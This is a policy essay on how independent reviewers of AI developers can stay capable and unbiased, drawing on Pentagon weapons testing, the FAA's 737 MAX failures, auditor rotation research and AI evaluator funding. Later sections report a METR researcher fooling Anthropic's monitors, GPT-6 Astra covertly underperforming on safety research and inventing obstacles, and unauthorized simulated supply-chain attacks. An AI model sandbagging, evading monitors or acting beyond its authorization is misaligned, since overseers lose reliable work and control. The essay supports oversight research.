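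A slightly later dispute over the Bradley, an armored infantry carrier, led to a different kind of test. James Burton, an Air Force colonel at the Pentagon, wanted the Army to fire real anti-tank weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition. The Army preferred to rely more on computer models and on shots at vehicles without live ammunition. It argued that blowing up expensive vehicles would teach it little, since everyone knew that ammunition explodes. Burton thought the models left out much of what kills a crew, such as fire and fumes. In 1986, Congress required realistic live-fire tests before full production, and in 1994 it added oversight of those tests to the Director's duties.

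Leaving out the ammunition was enough to make the Bradley look safer in tests, without falsifying any measurements. An AI developer can do something similar by testing a model without the tools that customers will give it.

### What the Director can demand

The Director's powers come from the U.S. Code's *Title 10*. The Director can:

- see all records and data in the Department of Defense that the Director considers necessary
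- send observers to watch the preparation and conduct of any operational test
- refuse written approval of a major program's test plan, including its funding, without which testing can't start
- decide how many copies of a major weapon the department buys for testing
- speak directly to the Defense Secretary without anyone else's approval

The military services run most of the tests, but the Director controls the test conditions by approving the plan. The Army and Burton had disagreed about those conditions.

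After the tests on a major program, the Director reports on whether they were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress receives the same report as the Defense Secretary, who can attach comments but can't remove anything. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic both kept the right to redact METR's reports. The department can't make a final decision to enter full-rate production until Congress has the report, so the Director can delay production. But the Director can't veto it, because the report doesn't have to be favorable.

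The U.S. Code also bars the manufacturer's employees from taking part in the operational test, except in jobs they would also do when troops use the weapon in combat. A contractor that helped develop a weapon can't help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance. The Director can hire such a contractor to advise on the test only if the Director explains in writing why its advice would be impartial. The Pentagon's inspector general reviews these exceptions.

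AI testing could borrow most of this. A developer's engineers often know best how to set up their model, and a tester who excludes them may underestimate what it can do. The engineers could help with the setup while the reviewer alone chooses the tasks and scores the results. AI testing could also adopt the funding rule, under which the weapon program pays for the test but doesn't choose the tester.

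The Director gets much of the office's technical help from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs a federally funded research center. Its staff analyze test results and manage a large store of test data. This gives a small office access to more specialists than it could employ, but the office depends on a contract for that access.

### The F-35 simulator

The F-35 is a stealth fighter made by Lockheed Martin. The military bought it to fight through dense, modern air defenses, but the Pentagon's outdoor ranges can't imitate those defenses well enough. Testers needed a simulator in which several pilots could fly together against an enemy's aircraft, missiles and electronic warfare. Simulation alone doesn't legally count as operational testing, so the simulator trials would supplement real flights.

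Lockheed was developing a simulator called VSim. DOT&E reported that in 2015 the F-35 program office took the job from Lockheed and gave it to a government team that included the Navy's aviation engineers. According to Overt Defense's *Full Rate F-35 Production Delayed Again* (2021), the program office had decided against expanding VSim for the purpose. The team started work on a replacement, the Joint Simulation Environment, at a naval air station in Maryland. This sounds like what an independent tester should want, because the company that made the aircraft would no longer build the test.

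The government team could build the simulated enemy and landscape, but it still needed Lockheed for an accurate model of the aircraft's sensors and software, which came from a Lockheed program known as "F-35 In-A-Box". The government and Lockheed got into a legal dispute over intellectual property. Lieutenant General Eric Fick, who ran the F-35 program at the time, blamed the dispute for a delay of two and a half years.

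The team also had to show that the simulator was accurate by comparing it with data from real flights. If the simulated radar's range were slightly too long, the aircraft would perform too well in every trial, and more trials wouldn't reveal the error. At one point DOT&E reported that significant work remained on this comparison and that the trials had no official date.

The trials were originally due in 2017 (Shephard Media, *F-35 full-rate production could slip, says DoD*). The department had hoped to decide on full-rate production in December 2019 (Navy Times, *DOD delays key F-35 tests, lowering chance of 2023 production decision*, 2023). Robert Behler, then the Director, tied the decision to approval of the simulator. Pilots completed the 64 simulated trials in 2023 (Aviation Week, *F-35 Program Finishes Long-Delayed Simulated Mission Trials*). The office issued its report in February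 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production the next month, more than four years late.

The Director had strong legal rights throughout. In 2018, Congress added a right to prompt access to data about simulations, including checks on their accuracy. But the law covers records "in the Department of Defense", which doesn't clearly include files that Lockheed kept. Even the data the department already had were of limited use until engineers turned them into an accurate model. An AI reviewer could similarly have a legal right to a developer's logs but no software that can search them. It would help to agree on the data format, the tools and the rights to use them before the review begins.

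The department kept buying aircraft in the meantime. Lockheed had delivered more than 700 to American and foreign forces before the trials were complete, according to Flying's *Snowballing Delays In F-35 Development Lead To Increased DOD Risk, GAO Says*. Production was still officially "low-rate", though Lockheed's target for 2020 was 141 aircraft. The missing report delayed a formal decision but not most of the purchases that the tests should have informed. A rule requiring outside tests before an AI model's release would have the same weakness if the developer could already use the model throughout the company.

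The version under test was also getting old. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* says the classified 2024 report assessed the aircraft's Block 3F configuration, with a separate annex on tests of the newer Block 4. AI models change much faster than aircraft, so a slow test could easily finish after the developer has replaced the model.

### The 2025 staff cuts

The office's legal powers also didn't protect it from staff cuts. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. A defense official told DefenseScoop that it had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel before the order, which therefore cut the total by more than half.

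Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to deploy the best weapons quickly (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). He also expected to save more than $300 million a year. That is almost $6 million for each of the 52 civilian jobs cut, so most of the savings would presumably have to come from contractors and other spending. The order also ended contractor support within seven days, although leaders could ask for a review if they considered a contractor necessary (The Washington Times, 2025).

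Congress didn't leave weapons testing to the military services alone because they want their weapons approved. There is still a reasonable case for a smaller independent office, since the services already run tests and a second review takes time. Particle.news' *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's weapons-testing watchdog* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and watchdog groups warned that the cuts could undermine independent oversight. The office had recently challenged the Army's claim that a hypersonic weapon was ready, and had documented the F-35's reliability and software problems.

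A year later, a GAO audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), supported much of that warning. The office's authorized civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The office also cut the number of programs it oversees from 265 to 173, for several reasons. Even so, it had nearly four programs per civilian post, up from about three before the cuts.

The loss of expertise was probably worse than the ratio suggests. Posts in land warfare fell from 19 to 5, while those in cyber assessment went from 10 to 9. The remaining staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented problems.

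The cuts also led to a work stoppage on a support contract, which disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO suggested considering whether the department needs its own data store instead of relying on the one managed by the Institute for Defense Analyses. An AI reviewer that keeps its transcripts with an outside company could also lose access to them, even if no developer interferes.

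The law requires the Director to have "sufficient professional staff" but doesn't specify a number, and the order went ahead anyway. By June 2026, the office was analyzing its workload and workforce in response to questions from Congress.

### A cyber range with no planted way in

The closest equivalent to such an office in AI is probably the UK AISI. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) called AISI's testing team the largest of any government-backed AI body in the world. The tests AISI owns include cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model attempts an attack from start to finish.

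Its earlier ranges contained a weak route that staff had planted for models to find. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, a small and weakly defended company network called The Last Ones. Testers can interpret a failure easily because they know that a way in exists. But a success is weaker evidence that a model could break into a real company's network, since real companies try not to leave such routes open.

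The UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, with stronger security and no planted route. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months.

The institute then tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards turned off. The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

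| Model | Completed runs in which it solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Twelve runs is a small sample, but it is enough here because if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78 percent, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be less than 5 percent.

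The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to interpret. Until one of the Astra models succeeded, nobody could be sure the range could be solved, so Sol's failures might only have meant that the network was secure. The comparison shows that Sol was much weaker under these conditions, but the institute noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions.

The models started, by mistake, with more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though without any login details. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that this amounted to a foothold inside the network. The test therefore shows that the models could get from a foothold to full compromise, but not how often they could get in from outside. If they could get the foothold only one time in five, for example, their overall success rate would be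 about 20 percent. The next version will test the two starting points separately.

The network also had automated security controls but no staff watching for attacks, so the result doesn't show whether defenders would have noticed and stopped the models. It was smaller than most company networks and had no real users or cloud systems. These limits are serious, but the institute was free to disclose them, and readers can adjust their conclusions.

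The institute said its results also supported OpenAI's conclusion that both Astra models had reached its "Critical" level of cyber risk. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. A test like this would be even more useful if a developer claimed that its model was below the threshold, because the developer would then benefit more from a mistaken claim.

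The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI announced its rating on November 17. Four days would have been far too short to design a new test, but the range already existed.

Using the range was also cheap. At the median cost, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra come to about $2,000, probably much less than the salaries for the five months of design and construction. The institute had expected the range to stay difficult for longer, but two models solved it on first use. Both succeeded every time, so evaluators can now compare them only on time and cost. A government that wants its own tests therefore has to keep paying for new ones.

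### What an owned test still can't show

An outsider with a cyber range and enough computing power can test a model with publicly available weights without the developer's permission. The UK AISI has run such models on The Last Ones, a cyber range, and in its internal tests in 2025 they were six to ten months behind the leading models. It also worked with its American counterpart on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a Chinese model.

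The developer of a closed model chooses which version the tester gets, and the choice can change the result. After the UK AISI reported on Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint. The institute found that this checkpoint did better and was the first model to complete both ranges it was then using. If the institute had published only the first result, readers would have underestimated what Anthropic already had. A tester can't correct for this without knowing what other versions exist.

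Test results also depend on how much computing the model is allowed to use. When the UK AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens per attempt, performance was still improving at the limit. The developer may have used far more in its own tests, and may know better ways to instruct the model. Without those details, a low score could reflect the test's computing limit more than the model's ability. The institute calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" for the same reason.

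A test with the safeguards off also does not show what members of the public can do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on higher-risk cybersecurity help and gave a smaller group of approved security users a more permissive version. To estimate the risk from release, a reviewer would also need to know how well the limits work, how OpenAI vets those users and how often people get past both.

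A test that reviewers own can also reveal bad behavior without explaining it. In September 2026, the UK AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute could measure the increase by itself, but explaining it would require OpenAI's training records and internal logs.

Some of these gaps would be easy to narrow. A developer could state how each model it supplies differs from its strongest model and from the one it plans to release. It could also give the best score it has achieved on similar tasks, with the computing budget and setup it used, and say whether training included anything resembling the test. The tester would still have to trust some of these answers, but it could check the claimed score by repeating the developer's setup on its own range.

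## Skills, pay and staff rotation among reviewers

The UK AISI needs people who can devise tasks that models still can't do, to replace the cyber range that models have beaten. Much of what such people know isn't written down. An engineer who has watched dozens of training runs can tell a harmless dip in a graph from a broken scoring program, and knows which alerts staff have learned to ignore. Someone who only reads the developer's reports learns this slowly, if at all.

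Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone for every role on the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understand. That may be too strict, since a reviewer can check a narrow safety claim without a team that covers every role. But a team with no one who has designed training rewards would struggle to judge whether a developer's rewards encourage cheating.

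METR's work inside Anthropic in early 2026 shows what a skilled reviewer adds. A METR researcher spent weeks playing a misbehaving model and trying to get past the company's monitors. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Models at that time did their hardest reasoning in text that monitors could read, so METR concluded that a model would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. A less skilled or less careful tester might have failed to beat the monitors and declared them sound, or beaten them and missed why a model probably couldn't.

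Even good reviewers' skills and methods go out of date. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes about half the time. In a 2026 job advertisement, METR described the test as close to saturation, the point at which the tasks are too easy to distinguish the best models, and expected to be running a replacement within 6 to 18 months. By November, METR's staff were reporting that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A reviewer who spends a year on other work may come back to find that the standard tests no longer distinguish the models.

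### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had far more legal power than any AI reviewer and still lost track of a critical piece of software. The law lets the FAA delegate approval of parts of a design to the manufacturer's employees. About 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them.

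The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal tail. The version Boeing first described to the FAA worked only in unusual high-speed maneuvers and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The new version relied on a single sensor and could move the tail by 2.5 degrees, repeatedly.

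The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not. Those officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from the sensor set off MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

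An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS and been too little involved to judge Boeing's work on it independently. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury later acquitted him.

More staff might have helped the FAA, but the people who heard about the change also weren't the ones who needed to know. The engineers had a legal right to ask about the system but saw no reason to, because they believed they already understood it. AI developers change their products much more often than Boeing does, so a reviewer who learned in August how a company's monitoring worked could easily be describing a system that no longer exists by October. Requiring developers to report changes that affect an earlier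 safety claim would help, though whoever receives the reports would still have to recognize which changes matter.

Delegation also leaves the checking to people whose careers depend on the company. Congressional investigators published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of responding employees who did this approval work said they felt undue pressure.

### Staff and pay

METR had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese article that relays an interview from Business Insider. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, told the interviewer that she would like the team to be many times larger, and that METR could raise the money but couldn't find enough qualified people. By November, METR listed at least 25 technical staff on its website. The six people it has assigned to Anthropic, which employs thousands, are equivalent to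 almost a quarter of that number.

The shortage persists despite high salaries. METR's top advertised salary was $503,000, according to the Business Insider interview. METR (2026) offered between $285,548 and $428,581 for an infrastructure engineer with at least eight years' experience. A METR advertisement for research jobs listed $250,000 to $450,000, and potentially much more for exceptional candidates. On its *Careers* page, METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at the top AI companies.

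Base salaries exclude shares, which developers give their staff and a nonprofit cannot. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A researcher who chose METR at $450,000 could therefore be giving up more than a million dollars a year. That people accept this suggests many reviewers care about the work itself, but it also limits METR's recruiting to the fairly small group who care that much and have the skills.

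Government institutes are further behind on pay. In 2025, the UK AISI advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, including an allowance on top of normal civil service pay. At the time it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, so its size has partly made up for its lower salaries. Most American civil servants could earn no more than $195,200 in 2025, which would make it very hard for CAISI to outbid even METR.

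An organization that can't afford to hire experienced people can train its own. Between March and June 2026, METR hired researchers from leading PhD programs and made some of its strongest infrastructure contractors employees. This is a sensible way to grow, but new graduates haven't worked on a large training run, and a reviewer can only learn what that involves from a developer or from someone who has worked for one.

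A review office can also lose staff much faster than it can train them. The Pentagon's test office, for example, lost most of its land warfare posts in 2025.

### How long reviewers stay

Suppose a new reviewer notices 40 percent of a company's problems in the first year, 60 percent in the second, 75 percent in the third and 80 percent from then on. Suppose too that the reviewer slowly makes friends and becomes more forgiving, so the share of noticed problems that the reviewer reports falls from 95 percent in the first year to 92, 88, 80, 70, 60 and finally 50 percent in the seventh. Multiplying the two gives the share of problems that reach the report:

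| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed and reported | 38% | 55% | 66% | 64% | 56% | 48% | 40% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a reviewer's average usefulness over the whole posting is highest, at about 56 percent, if they leave after four or five years. The reviewer is most useful in year three, but replacing them then would be a mistake because a newcomer starts at 38 percent. The best posting is shorter if capture sets in faster and longer if the site takes longer to learn.

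Established oversight bodies have settled on limits in roughly this range:

| Reviewer | Limit | Related rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspector at a US nuclear plant | Seven years at one site | Inspectors may not own shares in the nuclear companies on a prohibited list |
| Lead examiner at a large US national bank | Five years at one bank | Senior examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they examined |
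| Lead audit partner for a US public company | Five years, then five years away | Audit team members must wait a year before taking a top financial job at the client |
| Lead audit partner in the EU | Seven years, then three years away | A large public company must also normally change its audit firm after ten years, with some extensions |

Nuclear inspectors are allowed to stay two years longer than American bank examiners and audit partners, probably because a plant takes longer to learn. Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors live nearby, walk around the plant most working days and learn how it normally looks and sounds. But being on site doesn't guarantee that they will catch a serious problem. In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into its steel lid. The corrosion had gone on for years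 while the commission's resident inspectors worked at the plant.

Rotation limits of a year or more also won't stop reviewers from being captured within weeks. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, interviewed staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009 about why they had missed the growing danger in the banks. One of them recalled seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting. Chiodo worries about the same thing in AI, where embedded reviewers would get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

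The first embedded reviews in AI last between six weeks and four months, apart from METR's open-ended arrangement at Anthropic. Five-year limits are irrelevant to reviewers on the shorter terms, whose bigger problem seems to be unfamiliarity with the site. METR will have to think about rotation sooner. It could replace one or two of its six people each year, so that the others can show the newcomers where to find things. It could also ask someone who has never worked at Anthropic to read each draft and challenge whatever the team has begun to take for granted.

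### What studies of rotation have found

Researchers have tested rotation rules mostly on financial auditors, because companies publish accounts every year and the law requires partners to leave a client's audit on a known date. The results are mixed.

In a 2006 study of Australian companies, Peter Carey and Roger Simnett found that audit partners who had stayed with a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might fail. Their clients also more often just beat or just missed an earnings target, which may be a sign of manipulated figures. But a third measure, based on unusual accounting adjustments, showed no link with the length of the partner's stay. In China, Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang found in 2014 that auditors corrected clients' accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. This suggests that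 partners work harder when a colleague is about to see their files, and that successors take a fresh look.

Other studies cast doubt on the benefits of rotation. Chih-Ying Chen, Chan-Jane Lin and Yu-Chen Lin (2008) found that Taiwanese companies' accounts contained fewer suspicious adjustments the longer the same partner had worked on the audit. A 2014 study of American companies by Barri Litt and colleagues linked a change of partner with lower-quality accounts in the following two years. The largest American study, by Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz (2021), used confidential data from the audit regulator. It found no decline in quality as partners stayed and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it, although rotation did affect hours and fees.

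Evidence from factory audits supports rotation more strongly. In a 2016 paper, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill examined almost 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers to international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. They also reported fewer when the team had less experience or training, and when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit. Factories might have improved between visits, but the researchers tried to account for this.

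American bank supervision suggests alternating the reviewing institution as well as the person. Federal and state regulators take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi showed in 2014 that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state ones. This difference would have stayed hidden if only one regulator had examined each bank, though it doesn't prove that the federal examiners were right.

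This evidence gives only modest support for rotating individual reviewers and somewhat stronger support for having someone else repeat part of the work. The audit findings may also overstate how much rotation could help AI review, because a new audit partner inherits the previous partner's files and a stable set of accounting rules, while a new AI reviewer may find that both the models and the methods have changed.

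### Auditors the plant did not choose

Who chooses the reviewer may matter more than how long the reviewer stays. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the regulator and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose 233 for a new system. The other 240 carried on as before. Under the new system:

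- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, so the factory couldn't withhold it
- independent engineers measured a random fifth of the auditor's readings again
- in the second year, auditors whose readings matched the re-checks more closely earned more

Engineers also re-measured a sample of the factories audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. This means that of every 93 factories the auditors passed, at least 52 (56 percent) were over the limit. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, as one would expect if they had made up numbers with the limit in mind.

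Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly on the factories that hadn't hired them, so they evidently already knew how to measure smoke.

The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how much emissions vary between factories). The worst polluters cut the most, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Gujarat later adopted random assignment as policy.

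The experiment changed all four features together, so we don't know how much random assignment achieved by itself. The re-checks must have been a serious deterrent. Engineers re-checked a random fifth of readings, so an auditor who faked ten had about an 89 percent chance of having at least one fake checked.

Part of this applies directly to AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic choose their reviewers. METR takes no fee, which removes the Gujarat auditors' fear of an unpaid bill but not the other pressure they faced, the wish to be hired again the next year. METR wants to be given access again, and has disclosed that this influenced some of its judgments.

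The comparison is unfair to METR in some respects. METR publishes its reviews under its own name and would suffer badly if someone exposed a false one, while the Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator that rarely checked their work. Re-checking is also harder in AI. An engineer can take a second reading from the same chimney, but two capable reviewers could study the same evidence about scheming and disagree in good faith. Still, a second team could repeat a random fifth of the experiments or interviews behind a review, and the public could see how often the results held up.

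The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes something close to the Gujarat system. A federal clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors, help fund them with industry fees and assign them to audits as a neutral go-between. The fees would be opt-in, so a developer that expected a bad result might stay out. Auditors are also scarce. Random assignment works well when hundreds of firms can measure smoke, but perhaps only a handful of organizations could examine a large training run. Choosing at random among even four would stop a developer from picking the friendliest, as long as the developer couldn't veto the choice.

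### Moving between reviewer and developer

Reviewers need staff who have worked at developers, and those staff bring ties to their former employers. Besides Barnes, METR employs Tom Cunningham, who came from OpenAI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee also left for METR around September 2026. The UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had both worked at leading AI companies before joining.

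*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes both these moves and the rules for disclosing them. Evaluators who follow AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, must state whether anyone on the evaluation concurrently works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Cunningham worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his recent job there. METR also answered no for its November assessment of Anthropic, although it separately disclosed one evaluator's job talks with the company.

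Disclosing recent interests is ordinary in other fields. The scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AI evaluators could easily publish the same information, and there seems to be no good reason to omit it.

A ban on reviewing would have greater drawbacks than disclosure. If METR barred staff from reviewing a former employer for four years, their practical knowledge would be almost useless by the time they could apply it. A one-year recusal from reviewing that company alone would be a reasonable compromise. During that year, they could review a different company and teach colleagues how such companies work.

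Research on government staff who leave for private firms gives some support for a cooling-off period before reviewers can join a developer. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to law firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively than those who didn't, perhaps to show off their skill. A reviewer hoping to join Anthropic might try to impress it by finding a subtle flaw. That motive is weaker when the flaw would delay the company's next model, so a cooling-off period of about a year still seems wise, even though it will deter some applicants.

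Secondments, in which an employer lends someone to another organization for a fixed time, are another way to share knowledge. Britain's Takeover Panel has long borrowed staff from the banks and law firms it regulates, usually for about two years. An AI institute could borrow an engineer from one developer to explain training infrastructure, keep the engineer away from reviews of that company and its rivals, and pay the salary itself. The engineer would still expect to return to the developer, and rivals might refuse to share secrets with an institute that employed a competitor's engineer. Lending reviewers to developers, which is close to what METR is doing, avoids the second problem but increases the risk of capture.

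Shares are easier to deal with, because a reviewer can do the job without owning any. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* bars the organization from owning stakes in developers and recuses anyone with a significant financial interest, including through a spouse or dependent. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also requires staff with a financial interest to step aside. Bak-Coleman points out that no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal that a reviewer had given their shares to a sibling.

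The same checklist is lenient about competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid a developer's rival from controlling an evaluator. The public record doesn't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

### Donors and effective altruism

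Reviewers disagree about whether to take developers' money. Apollo Research normally asks the companies it works for to pay the market rate, never in return for a particular result. It thinks evaluation should become a normal profession. METR refuses such payments and is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) rules out ownership by a developer, other significant business with one, and payment that depends on the findings, so an evaluator could still charge a flat fee.

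Donations can also come from people with a stake in the findings. Transluce, which is about to assess OpenAI, received 32 percent of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce publishes these figures and says the gifts came without restrictions. In an undated post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR has since banned such gifts, which was an improvement.

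Many of the remaining donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing AI disasters. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that help start evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies had the same ties to the groups that assessed them. He also cites METR's test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less.

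Gyges traces funding links between METR and Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. The foundation funded the organization from which METR separated. It also funded a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that program recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the foundation meant the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. Reviewers can also have personal ties to developers. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

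METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to judging models. They have a point, because outside reviewers who excluded everyone with a former colleague or friend at a developer might have almost nobody left who could do the work. But their reply explains why the ties exist and doesn't show that they are harmless.

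Critics also disagree about how the ties would bias findings. A donor who fears disaster might like alarming findings, while an investor in Anthropic might prefer reassuring ones. These pressures don't reliably cancel out. A report that a model is astonishingly capable could suit both, because it will worry the donor and may please the investor. Readers should perhaps be most careful with such findings and check whether people outside the movement have reproduced them.

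Evaluators with other backgrounds would help, but they have their own interests. Accenture, which Anthropic has engaged as an evaluator, is a consulting company that may want to sell services built on AI. The defense contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for paying clients. The best available remedy is probably to give the same questions to teams with different backers and publish their disagreements.

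### When the review tool belongs to the developer

None of these rules cover the AI models that reviewers increasingly use to read transcripts, write test software and search for suspicious behavior. The best models come from the companies under review. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it was one of the models involved in the attack.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse at some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16 percent when it was presented as capabilities research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behavior, and the company did not find its exact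 cause.

The drop coincided with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which included uncomfortable tasks such as teaching models to evade monitors. Reading transcripts for a reviewer might not raise the same doubts. Sol, the model METR had used, showed essentially no gap, so the finding doesn't mean that past reviews were wrong. But a reviewer can't assume that a model that excels at ordinary coding will try equally hard when asked to investigate AI misconduct.

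A reviewer is also unlikely to notice such a gap by accident. A tester would need about 490 independent items under each description to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 10 and 16 percent at the usual significance threshold. A team that tried 50 under each would probably see nothing unusual.

The model may also behave differently depending on who it believes is asking. In August 2026, Transluce reported that leading models showed such differences, which were small on average, and were more cautious with employees of AI companies. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer reveal in their reasoning that they have recognized the person.

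Reviewers could use a model from a different company, which at least has no part in the events under investigation. That would mean sending one developer's confidential transcripts to a competitor, unless the parties ran the model in a secure enclave. A model with downloadable weights avoids this because the reviewer can run it on a private machine, where no developer can alter it or read the questions. Such models are less capable, so they will miss some things that a better model would catch.

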